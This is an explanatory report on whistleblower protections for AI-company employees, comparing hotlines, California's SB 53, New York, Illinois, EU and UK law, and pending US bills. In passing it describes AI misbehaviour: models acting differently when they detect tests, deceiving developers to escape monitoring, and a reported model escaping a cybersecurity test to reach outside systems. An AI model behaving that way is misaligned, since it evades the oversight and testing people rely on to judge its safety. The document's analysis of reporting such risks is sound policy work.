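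None of this would stop a company from firing the engineer. Croxton and colleagues therefore wanted to combine their hub with a ban on retaliation, modelled on SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, hotline staff must tell callers that there is no general federal protection for AI warnings.

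### Trade secrets and dangerous details

The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies steal secrets by hiring each other's staff. Such a law could also protect someone who published details that helped criminals or foreign governments copy a dangerous capability. A hotline needs enough information to judge a risk without becoming another way for these details to leak.

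Since 2016, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Telling Frazier's volunteers would not be covered unless they were lawyers or the engineer reached officials through them. Even if she spoke directly to an official, she might not qualify, because she has found a worrying pattern rather than a suspected violation of law.

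The danger-based test that the Institute for Law & AI favours might still protect the engineer from retaliation. The institute suggests that if companies worried about their secrets leaking, legislators could limit this protection to reports made to a designated government office or hotline. This compromise would probably make the law easier to pass. But if the office ignored the engineer, the law would not protect her if she then took her evidence to a newspaper or an independent safety organisation, as the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted staff to be able to do.

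Hotline staff can often learn what they need without hearing any secrets. The engineer might say that the model refused 95% of dangerous requests when they looked like tests and 60% when they did not. An expert could use those figures to judge the problem, but they would not help a competitor copy the model. If a model had given useful instructions for making a weapon, she could report the type of weapon and how often the model helped, and leave out the instructions. Croxton and colleagues recommend forms that let contributors give a lot of detail but require very little of it. If officials needed more, they could inspect the records at the company, so she would not have to copy any files.

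Warner's bill would exempt submissions from public records requests and preserve any trade secret protection they had, but these provisions would not prevent theft. A database describing unfixed weaknesses in several companies' models would attract hackers, so its staff should store the most sensitive details separately and delete them once they are no longer useful.

### What the caller hears back

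Bullock and Arnold argue that people are more willing to accept the risks of speaking up if they expect someone to use what they report. The European whistleblower tool lets whistleblowers track the progress of their reports, and the complaints tool gives each complaint a reference number. Warner's bill would assign a single identifier to reports about the same incident, but would not require NIST to tell contributors what happened to their reports.

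Regulators often cannot discuss an investigation, even with the person whose report prompted it. They can still confirm that someone with the right expertise has read the report, ask for anything that is missing and tell her when to expect another message. If a hotline promises an answer by a certain date, it also gives an employee who is thinking of going public, like Eve in William Saunders' example, a reason to wait until then, which gives the company time to fix the problem.

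Callers whose reports go no further also need an explanation. The single screener in the example above turns away about 44 calls a year, of which 1.2 on average are serious. If the screener tells each caller what evidence would change her mind, the engineer can rerun her test with better prompts and call back.

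## What does the law protect when an AI employee reports a risk?

A hotline adviser can tell an engineer how to report a danger, but only the law can stop her employer from punishing her for it. Suppose she discovers that her company's test environment for a new model can reach the open internet, so a model with hacking skills could attack outside computers. No rule forbids the connection, and her managers won't close it because that would delay the tests. If she reports it to the authorities and loses her job, her chances in court depend mostly on where she works.

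### Federal and state labour law

The United States has no general law that protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. Congress has protected them one industry or subject at a time, and the Institute for Law & AI cites railway workers and food company employees as examples. The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies across industries, but it protects complaints about workplace safety, and the engineer is mainly worried about the public. The laws that protect financial whistleblowers would help her only if she suspected something like fraud against investors. Congress has not passed a similar law for AI employees, although several bills would create one.

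Where no statute applies, an employee might still have a claim under the common law, which judges develop from case to case. Courts typically forbid employers to fire someone for a reason that violates clearly established public policy, and firing someone for warning of a public danger sometimes does. But the rules vary by state, and even a lawyer often cannot predict how a court will apply them, so an employee may have to decide whether to speak without knowing if she is protected.

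Most people who work on frontier models are in California. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. She can report it to a government agency, her superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law protects her even if she is mistaken, but she must suspect a violation, and the engineer has none to suspect. LawAI's later analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, adds that section 1102.5 leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to evaluate models and search for weaknesses.

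New York's general law would help her more. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, as published by the New York State Senate, protects an employee who reports something she reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if it breaks no law. Her job does not have to involve safety. According to *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025), she must normally make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before she goes to a public body. The engineer has already made that effort.

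An open connection is more specific than a general fear about future models, because an official could check it today. The employee would still have to explain how it might hurt someone, for example by citing earlier tests in which the model broke into simulated hospital networks. LawAI notes that New York's law covers significant harm to even one person.

### Who can use California's SB 53

California filled part of the gap in its general law with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It imposes extra duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information,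 and only OpenAI as a large one. Others have very probably crossed both thresholds since.

SB 53's main protections apply to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a theft of model weights that causes injury or property damage, a loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone, and harm from what the law calls a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk.

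It is unclear how many people this definition covers. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security helps prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could include a substantial share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. If the engineer maintains the test environment, she can reasonably argue that containing the model is part of her job. A colleague who writes billing software and notices the same connection would have a much harder time making that argument.

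### What a covered employee can report

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. In both cases she needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, not proof.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did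 it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The threshold depends on how bad the incident would be, not on the expected number of deaths. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people in a single incident, and another has a 90% chance of killing 40. Expected deaths are 10 for the first and 36 for the second, but only the first can qualify. A court would still have to decide whether a 1% chance is "material", a term the law does not define.

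LawAI objects that an employee is unlikely to be able to make such calculations for a new technology, and that the uncertainty will keep people quiet. It also notes that the law excludes hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents, and any cyberattack directed by a human, however large.

The engineer would probably rely on the risk of an unsupervised cyberattack. An open connection alone would be weak evidence of a catastrophe. Her case would be much stronger if tests had shown that the model could disable a power grid, or if the model had already tried to leave its test environment.

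### Who may receive the report

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists or independent safety organisations, even in an emergency.

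SB 53 also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, as a protected recipient of employees' reports. An employee can still report a violation of law to that office under section 1102.5, but SB 53 does not protect her if she reports a catastrophic risk there that involves no violation.

Protecting the engineer would not close the connection, either. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. He could pass her warning to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law requires him to first weigh risks to trade secrets and security.

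SB 53 has had a wider effect by making some safety policies legally binding. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If it skips a test that its framework requires, any employee, not only a covered employee, can now report this as a violation of law under section 1102.5. But the company writes the framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

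### Notices and the anonymous channel

Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights. It can either post a notice in the workplace, with equivalent notices for new and remote staff, or send a written notice each year and make sure every covered employee acknowledges it. An engineer who receives a personal notice has evidence that her company considers her covered.

A large developer must also give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report anonymously inside the company. It must update the sender every month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This meets part of the 2024 letter's second principle, because the board learns of the concern.

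The law does not explain what makes a reporting process reasonable. LawAI warns that a company could put its own lawyers in charge of the process, even though they represent the company. The law also does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the sender, and limiting the channel to covered employees leaves fewer people to suspect.

An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel as the legislature intended and still have no claim under SB 53 if her name leaked.

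Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make or enforce an agreement that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. A checklist republished by Mondaq in 2026 advises company lawyers to review their non-disclosure agreements for this reason. Those agreements can still stop an employee from talking to a newspaper. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, which could matter to people working on military projects.

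### Proving retaliation in California

If the company dismisses the engineer, SB 53 requires her to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for legitimate reasons even without the report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets a similar burden of proof for financial whistleblowers and their employers.

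She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. She only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues into silence. The order stays in force if the company appeals. This could be one of the law's most valuable provisions for AI staff, because cases can take years and an engineer with unvested shares could lose most of her pay long before a trial. Trevor Murray was still waiting for a final verdict thirteen years after UBS dismissed him.

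If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that amount in less than eleven minutes. The $1 million penalty applies to failures such as publishing false statements or hiding an incident, not to retaliation.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises SB 53 for lacking proper remedies and a proper time limit for bringing a claim. LawAI reads the law more favourably, because a whistleblower who sues could also win damages under existing labour law.

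### The case for a narrow law

An early draft of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Winshell reported criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The final text supports the complaint about eligibility. It excludes contractors, and employees without safety responsibilities who report a catastrophic risk are protected only if they also suspect a violation.

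But legislators widened the range of concerns people could report. The early draft required a risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, and the final law lowered the threshold to more than 50. The only other reports the draft protected were those about a company's false or misleading statements on how it managed such risks. The final law protects reports of any violation of its rules for developers.

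LawAI acknowledges that limiting the law to covered employees has one advantage. The people responsible for preventing incidents are probably best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed. That matters because the Attorney General's office may have few people who can assess a technical warning. Political caution also favoured a narrow bill, because the governor had vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious predecessor.

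The argument for protecting only experts is not very convincing. An expert's report may deserve more attention, but that doesn't justify letting a company fire a network technician who found the open connection first. Requiring reasonable cause already excludes people with no basis for their fears.

The protection employees get depends largely on how officials and courts interpret the law. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the protections are inadequate as written but that the state's interpretation could make them adequate. The Attorney General could help by publishing a broad reading of "covered employee", although a court might disagree with it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes several choices that California still faced in November 2026, including which companies the law should cover. From January 2027, the Attorney General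 must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports his office has reviewed, which may give the first indication of how many people use the law.

### New York's and Illinois's AI laws

New York's RAISE Act no longer contains employee protections. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. In March 2026, Hochul signed an amended version that removed all of these protections, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

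Section 740 still applies, so this matters less than it might seem. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, expressly preserves rights under other laws. Once the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, section 740 will also protect an employee who reasonably believes that her company has violated the Act, for example by ignoring its own safety framework. But an engineer who looks for her rights in the state's AI law will not find any, and may not think to check its general labour law.

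Illinois's SB 315 became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its employee section closely follows California's SB 53, with the same definition of a covered employee, the same threshold for catastrophic risk and the same monthly updates. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. But it omits California's rules on the burden of proof, temporary court orders and legal fees, and states that the Act creates no private right to sue over violations.

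An Illinois engineer would be better off using the state's general Whistleblower Act. It already protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about an activity that she believes in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". She does not need to be a covered employee, and the danger does not need to involve 50 casualties. The new law amends this act to also forbid retaliation for reporting violations of the AI law.

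The Illinois law also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts a covered employee's report from public records requests if the report is "made under Section 30", but the provisions on employee reports are in Section 20. Officials would probably treat this as a slip, but an employee should ask about it before she sends anything that identifies her.

### The European Union's three routes

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, sets minimum protections that every member state must put into national law. It covers breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extended it to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. Before then, an AI employee could rely on the directive only if her concern fell into an area the directive already covered.

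The directive protects far more people than SB 53 does. It covers contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former employees, along with a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers SB 53's lack of protection for relatives a weakness, because both members of a couple in the San Francisco area often work in AI.

The engineer could report inside her company, to the authorities or, under certain conditions, to the public. A company with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. It has seven days to acknowledge her report and then three months to tell her what it has done or plans to do. She can go to the authorities without using this channel first. They have the same deadlines but can take six months instead of three in justified cases. Reports to EU institutions count as reports to the authorities.

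She can go to the press if the authorities have not taken appropriate action by their deadline. She can also go straight to the press if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or that the authorities would do little because, for example, they are colluding with the company.

If she reported to the company first and then to the authorities, and both used all the time allowed, she would wait about six and a half months before she could go public for lack of action. If the authorities took the longer period, she would wait about nine and a half. The company could finish testing the model and release it well before then, so the exception for imminent danger may matter more to AI staff than the normal timetable.

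In court, she would have to show only that she made a report the directive covers and then suffered harm. The court would presume retaliation, and the company would have to prove that it acted for justified reasons. This is better for her than California's rule, which requires her to show that her report contributed to the decision. No contract can waive these rights. She is also not liable for revealing confidential information if she reasonably believed that doing so was necessary to expose the breach.

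The engineer's report may not be protected, because the directive covers reports of breaches and no rule forbids the connection. But the directive defines a breach to include conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules, even if it is not strictly unlawful. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks and keep the models secure, so the engineer could argue that leaving the connection open defeats the purpose of those duties. Her company would reply that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Article 87 has applied for only a few months, so there is no settled case law on the question.

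Some member states go further than the directive requires. Ireland protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, and France protects people who report a threat to the general interest. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Dublin, so an employee there might have a much stronger case than a colleague elsewhere in the EU.

### The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind is based in London, where the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 applies. The act protects workers who report crimes and breaches of legal duties. It also protects a report that a person's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", as long as the worker reasonably believes this and thinks reporting it is in the public interest. The danger does not have to be illegal or threaten more than one person.

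The word "likely" could leave some warnings unprotected. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted it in the same part of the act to mean more probable than not. An engineer who thinks there is a 5% chance that the model will hurt someone would fail that test. She could argue instead that the open connection is endangering people now, just as a missing guard rail endangers people before anyone falls.

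The conditions for legal protection become stricter as an employee takes her concern further outside the company. If she tells her managers or a lawyer about a problem, she is protected as long as her belief in it is reasonable. If she reports to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other recipient on an official list, she must also reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and that the problem falls within that recipient's remit.

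The list includes no AI regulator because Britain does not have one. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, did not exist when ministers drew up the list in 2014, and amendments up to 2025 did not add it. The engineer could try the Health and Safety Executive, whose responsibilities include dangers to the public from people's work, although AI models are far outside what it usually handles.

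She may still be protected if she goes to the institute or a newspaper. The law allows this kind of wider disclosure if a worker has already told her employer substantially the same thing, is not acting for personal gain, reasonably believes the information is substantially true and acts reasonably in all the circumstances. A tribunal would consider how serious the danger was, whom she told and what her employer had done about it. A private report to the institute would be fairly easy to defend because her managers declined to act, but publishing the address of the exposed network would be harder to defend.

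Any contract term that bars a protected disclosure is void, and compensation for someone dismissed for making one is uncapped. But the disclosure must have been the main reason for the dismissal, which is harder to prove than under California's standard, where it need only be a "contributing factor". An employee with less than two years' service generally has to prove the main reason herself.

### The engineer's chances

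The table shows how each law would treat the engineer if she reported the connection to officials or to the press, assuming she works where the law applies and has some evidence that the model could do harm.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Does it protect a report to officials? | Does it protect a report to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Yes | No, unless another subject such as securities fraud is involved | No |
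| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | No, because she suspects no violation | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Only if she is a covered employee and can point to a catastrophic risk | No |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Probably, since she has told her employer | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | No employee protections | No |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Yes | Probably | No |
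| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | Only on the same conditions as SB 53 | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, for the AI Act since August 2026 | Uncertain, because there may be no breach | Only if there is a breach and the conditions for going public are met |
| UK, Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes | Possibly, if the danger qualifies and falls within the recipient's remit | Possibly, if going to the press was reasonable |

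In California, the engineer may have risked dismissal even before she contacted any official. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect complaints to managers only if the concern itself qualifies. If hers does not, the company could dismiss her for asking her managers to close the connection, and she would have to rely on the common law.

Before she raises it again, she should read the company's published safety framework. If the company is a large developer and promised in the framework to test dangerous models offline, leaving the connection open may violate SB 53. Both she and the colleague who writes billing software could then report it under section 1102.5.

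## What would the bills before the US Congress change?

The engineer who found the open connection has a much better case in New York than in California, and federal law does little for her in either state. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help her most of the bills before Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would forbid companies nationwide to punish her for warning the authorities about a danger from AI, even if nobody had broken the law.

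### Who and what the bill covers

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any business, regardless of its revenue or computing power. Their jobs need not involve safety, so someone who writes billing software would have the same rights as someone who works on safety. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* lists this wider coverage as one of the bill's two main differences from California's SB 53.

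Staff could report an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. For example, if an engineer found an open connection that a hacker could use to copy a model, the engineer could report it without having to argue that anyone would be hurt.

Employees could also report an "AI violation". This includes any violation of federal law that is related to AI or committed while developing, deploying or using it. It also includes a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The employee would only need to reasonably believe that what she reports fits one of these definitions.

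The engineer's managers know about the connection and have refused to close it, so she can argue that they failed to respond appropriately. A colleague who went to an official before telling any manager would find that harder to argue, because the company would not have had a chance to respond.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress delete the words about an appropriate response. It argues that a whistleblower would otherwise have to show both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, "however cosmetic or insufficient". For example, if the managers had promised to review the connection next quarter, a court would have to decide whether that was appropriate.

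The reasonable-belief standard makes this less of a burden than Gitau and colleagues suggest. The wording is also defensible, since any powerful model poses some danger and legislators may want to target companies that handle it badly. But the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so employees would have to wait for courts to define one.

### How serious a danger must be

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the statute that protects federal employees, so courts have already interpreted it. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post that she had too few officers. In her case, *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court told judges to consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable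 conditions would not qualify. Chambers won her job back in 2011.

So Sayidali and colleagues are right that the standard does not require a catastrophe. Chambers had warned about traffic accidents, among other things. SB 53, by contrast, protects warnings of danger only if the risk is catastrophic.

The engineer would have the most trouble showing that the harm was likely, because her company could say that a model was unlikely to leave its test environment and attack anyone. That became harder to argue in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned officials beforehand, and Sayidali and colleagues use the incident to show this gap.

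A warning about models that nobody has trained yet would still face serious difficulty. Courts hearing cases under the new law could depart from *Chambers*, which interpreted a different statute, but they would probably start from it.

### From a report to a court case

Under the bill, staff could take a concern to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believed had the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and independent safety organisations are not on the list. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation might not qualify either, because it tests models but does not regulate companies. The bill would not create a hotline or require anyone who received a report to act on it.

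An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, using the procedure in an existing law that protects aviation workers. The burden of proof would be much the same as under SB 53. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial.

Gitau and colleagues, like Legal 500, describe the bill as giving employees six years to bring a claim. But in the US Senate text, that limit applies only to lawsuits, and employees must complain to the Labor Department before they can sue. The aviation law allows only 90 days for that complaint. If the same deadline applied, an employee who relied on the six-year figure could miss it and lose her claim. Congress could prevent this by writing a longer complaint deadline into the bill.

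An employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. The bill would not fine the company, but Gitau and colleagues propose a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. They also want courts to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of her report, unless the company can show otherwise.

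An employee on a work visa who loses her job can also lose her right to stay in the country, and she may have to leave long before she wins a case. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending, if she can credibly show that retaliation put her visa at risk.

### Contracts, outside testers and shares

An employee could not sign away her rights under the bill, even by agreeing to take disputes to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court hearing, before using the bill's procedures.

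Sayidali and colleagues object that this helps only someone who has already spoken up. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. It found that broad non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues propose copying the SEC's rule and making it illegal to impose an agreement that impedes reporting. This should be one of the easier gaps to close, since the SEC has enforced its own rule for years.

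A second gap affects people who test a developer's models but aren't paid by the developer. A researcher at an independent testing organisation may discover that a developer has published only the favourable results. The bill would stop her own employer from punishing her, but the developer could still cut off her access to its models. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can justify cutting off access, but they worry that a developer could also do this to someone whose findings it disliked.

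Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who has a written agreement with a developer giving them access to a non-public system or related safety information. This limit seems sensible, because without it any customer who had complained about a chatbot could claim that the company suspended her account in retaliation.

The bill also does not say whether lost pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer earned that median, half of it in equity, and was out of work for a year, a court that doubled only her salary would award her $557,000, the same as her total pay for the year. If the court also counted her equity, she would get about $1.1 million.

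So for pay earned during that year, the doubling could roughly cancel out the exclusion of equity. The larger risk is to shares she received earlier and has not sold. These may have risen greatly in value, and if the company's shares are not publicly traded, a court might consider the loss too speculative to compensate. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add a sentence stating that taking back equity can be unlawful retaliation. This would also deter companies from making the kind of threat Daniel Kokotajlo faced.

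### Objections to the bill

In *A Right to Warn*, a Lawfare podcast, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that "at most" the bill did not go far enough. But one could reasonably argue that it goes too far.

The bill defines AI broadly, although it excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. It defines a violation even more broadly, to include any federal offence committed while using AI. If a clinic used a machine-learning tool to prepare false invoices for the government, a clerk who reported the fraud could claim protection under a law written for AI companies. She deserves protection, but her employer might not know that the law applied to it. Congress could limit this part of the bill to offences in which the AI system mattered to the wrongdoing.

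Companies may also worry about trade secrets. The bill does not specify how much confidential information an employee may reveal, and it protects only "lawful" acts. The existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials covers reports of suspected violations of law. If the engineer revealed a secret to explain a danger that broke no law, her company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. A clear rule allowing disclosures in confidence to named officials would help both employees and companies.

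Some employees who already expect to be dismissed might also file a report to protect themselves. Under the bill, the employer can defeat such a claim by proving that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The 90-day presumption that Gitau and colleagues propose would make this tactic more attractive, though employers could still rebut the presumption with evidence such as earlier performance reviews.

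The burden of complying seems modest. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, advised companies to add AI risks to their internal reporting systems and train managers to handle reports, whether or not the bill passed.

### Would rewards help?

The bill would not pay people for reporting. Legal 500 notes that someone who exposes fraud against the government may already earn money under the False Claims Act. An employee might qualify if her company sold a model to a federal agency and lied about the model's safety tests, but she would earn nothing for reporting a danger that involved no fraud.

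SB 53's largest penalty is $1 million, and the SEC pays awards only when penalties exceed $1 million. If Congress dropped that threshold but kept the SEC's award rate of 10% to 30%, a whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000 of that penalty. An Anthropic engineer receives roughly $245,000 to $317,000 in equity every year, according to pay figures that Gitau and colleagues cite.

Protecting an employee's shares could be worth much more to her than a reward of this size. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks she has a 30% chance of being fired if she reports a risk. If she would have a 20% chance of recovering the shares after being fired, her expected loss is 0.3 × 0.8 × $2 million, or $480,000. A law that raised her chance of recovering them to 60% would reduce that loss by $240,000, which is eight times the expected value of a 10% chance at a $300,000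 reward ($30,000).

Larger fines would change this calculation. A $50 million fine would produce an award of $5 million to $15 million, and a 10% chance of that award would be worth at least $500,000. But larger awards would also give people more reason to send weak tips or delay their reports.

A share of a fine also cannot reward a warning about a danger that is legal, which is the kind of warning the bill is meant to encourage. Congress could pay for these warnings from public funds, but an official would have to decide which dangers had been real, perhaps after a company had fixed the problem and no harm had occurred. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting whistleblowers receive their unvested company shares early. This would not require a fine, and it would address the loss many AI employees fear.

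### The bills' progress

Senator Grassley's bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release from his office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. But a year after the bill's introduction, BillTrack50 still listed the referral to the committee as the last action.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Legal 500 reported that the bill was still pending on 5 November, but did not say who had stopped it or why. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

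John Kennedy made one such attempt, for a bill that would require advanced AI systems to have a "kill switch". Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better first and that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The other attempt may have been Grassley's, but Paul was objecting to a requirement to change products, which Grassley's bill does not contain.

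Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had tried another route in June by filing an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress treats that bill as essential, so Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment had the best chance of reaching a vote. They also say it would extend protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covers independent contractors. Filing an amendment does not add it to the bill, and the Congressional Record shows the Senate ordering amendments to the same bill "to lie on the table", where they have no effect unless the Senate takes them up.

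Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They later split it into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, contains the safety rules for the most powerful models.

| Proposal | What it would do about reporting | Position at the start of December 2026 |
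|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | Forbid retaliation against staff who report to officials, Congress or their managers | Pending, after the attempt at fast passage failed |
| Grassley–Coons amendment | Add nearly identical protections to the defence bill | Filed in June; Congress has not finished the defence bill |
| Great American AI Act draft | Add its own whistleblower protections, among many other provisions | Split into separate bills |
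| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Require developers to report safety incidents and accept outside reviews | Trahan is rewriting it |

Under the FRONTIER Act, companies rather than individual employees would report incidents. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would be closer to a safety reporting system because it would create a voluntary programme and a national database for reporting AI flaws.

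These proposals will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In mid-November, the House and Senate still had to agree on a final defence bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with defence spending, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported, so an argument over the military budget could delay any whistleblower protections attached to the bill. Separate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

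Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. They will have 56 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but most bills need 60 votes there to overcome a determined minority. A reintroduced whistleblower bill would therefore need some Republican support.

### What could happen to state protections

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Grassley's bill has no pre-emption provision, so it would mostly add to what the states already offer. The Great American AI Act draft would override state laws on how developers build AI models for three years, unless Congress renewed the provision. Saxena reports that it would leave in place state rules on how people use AI, as well as general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws.

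Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The employee protections in California's SB 53 could disappear with the rest of that law. A court might preserve them by ruling that they govern how a company treats its staff, not how it builds models, but employees would have to wait for that ruling.

The general whistleblower laws in California and New York would probably survive, but they might protect fewer reports. If Congress cancelled the duty in SB 53 to follow a published safety framework without replacing it, an engineer whose company skipped a test required by its framework would have no violation to report. If Congress wrote an equivalent duty into federal law, California's general law would still protect her, because it also covers reports of federal violations. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to write plans for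 managing severe risks, so her protection would largely depend on whether the final version also required them to follow those plans.

Gitau and colleagues criticise Grassley's bill for covering violations of federal law but not of state AI laws. Moving safety duties from state to federal law would partly solve that problem, provided Congress also passed the whistleblower bill. Obernolte supports both. He co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill and helped write the draft that would override state laws. If Congress passed only that draft, an engineer in California could have less protection than she has now.

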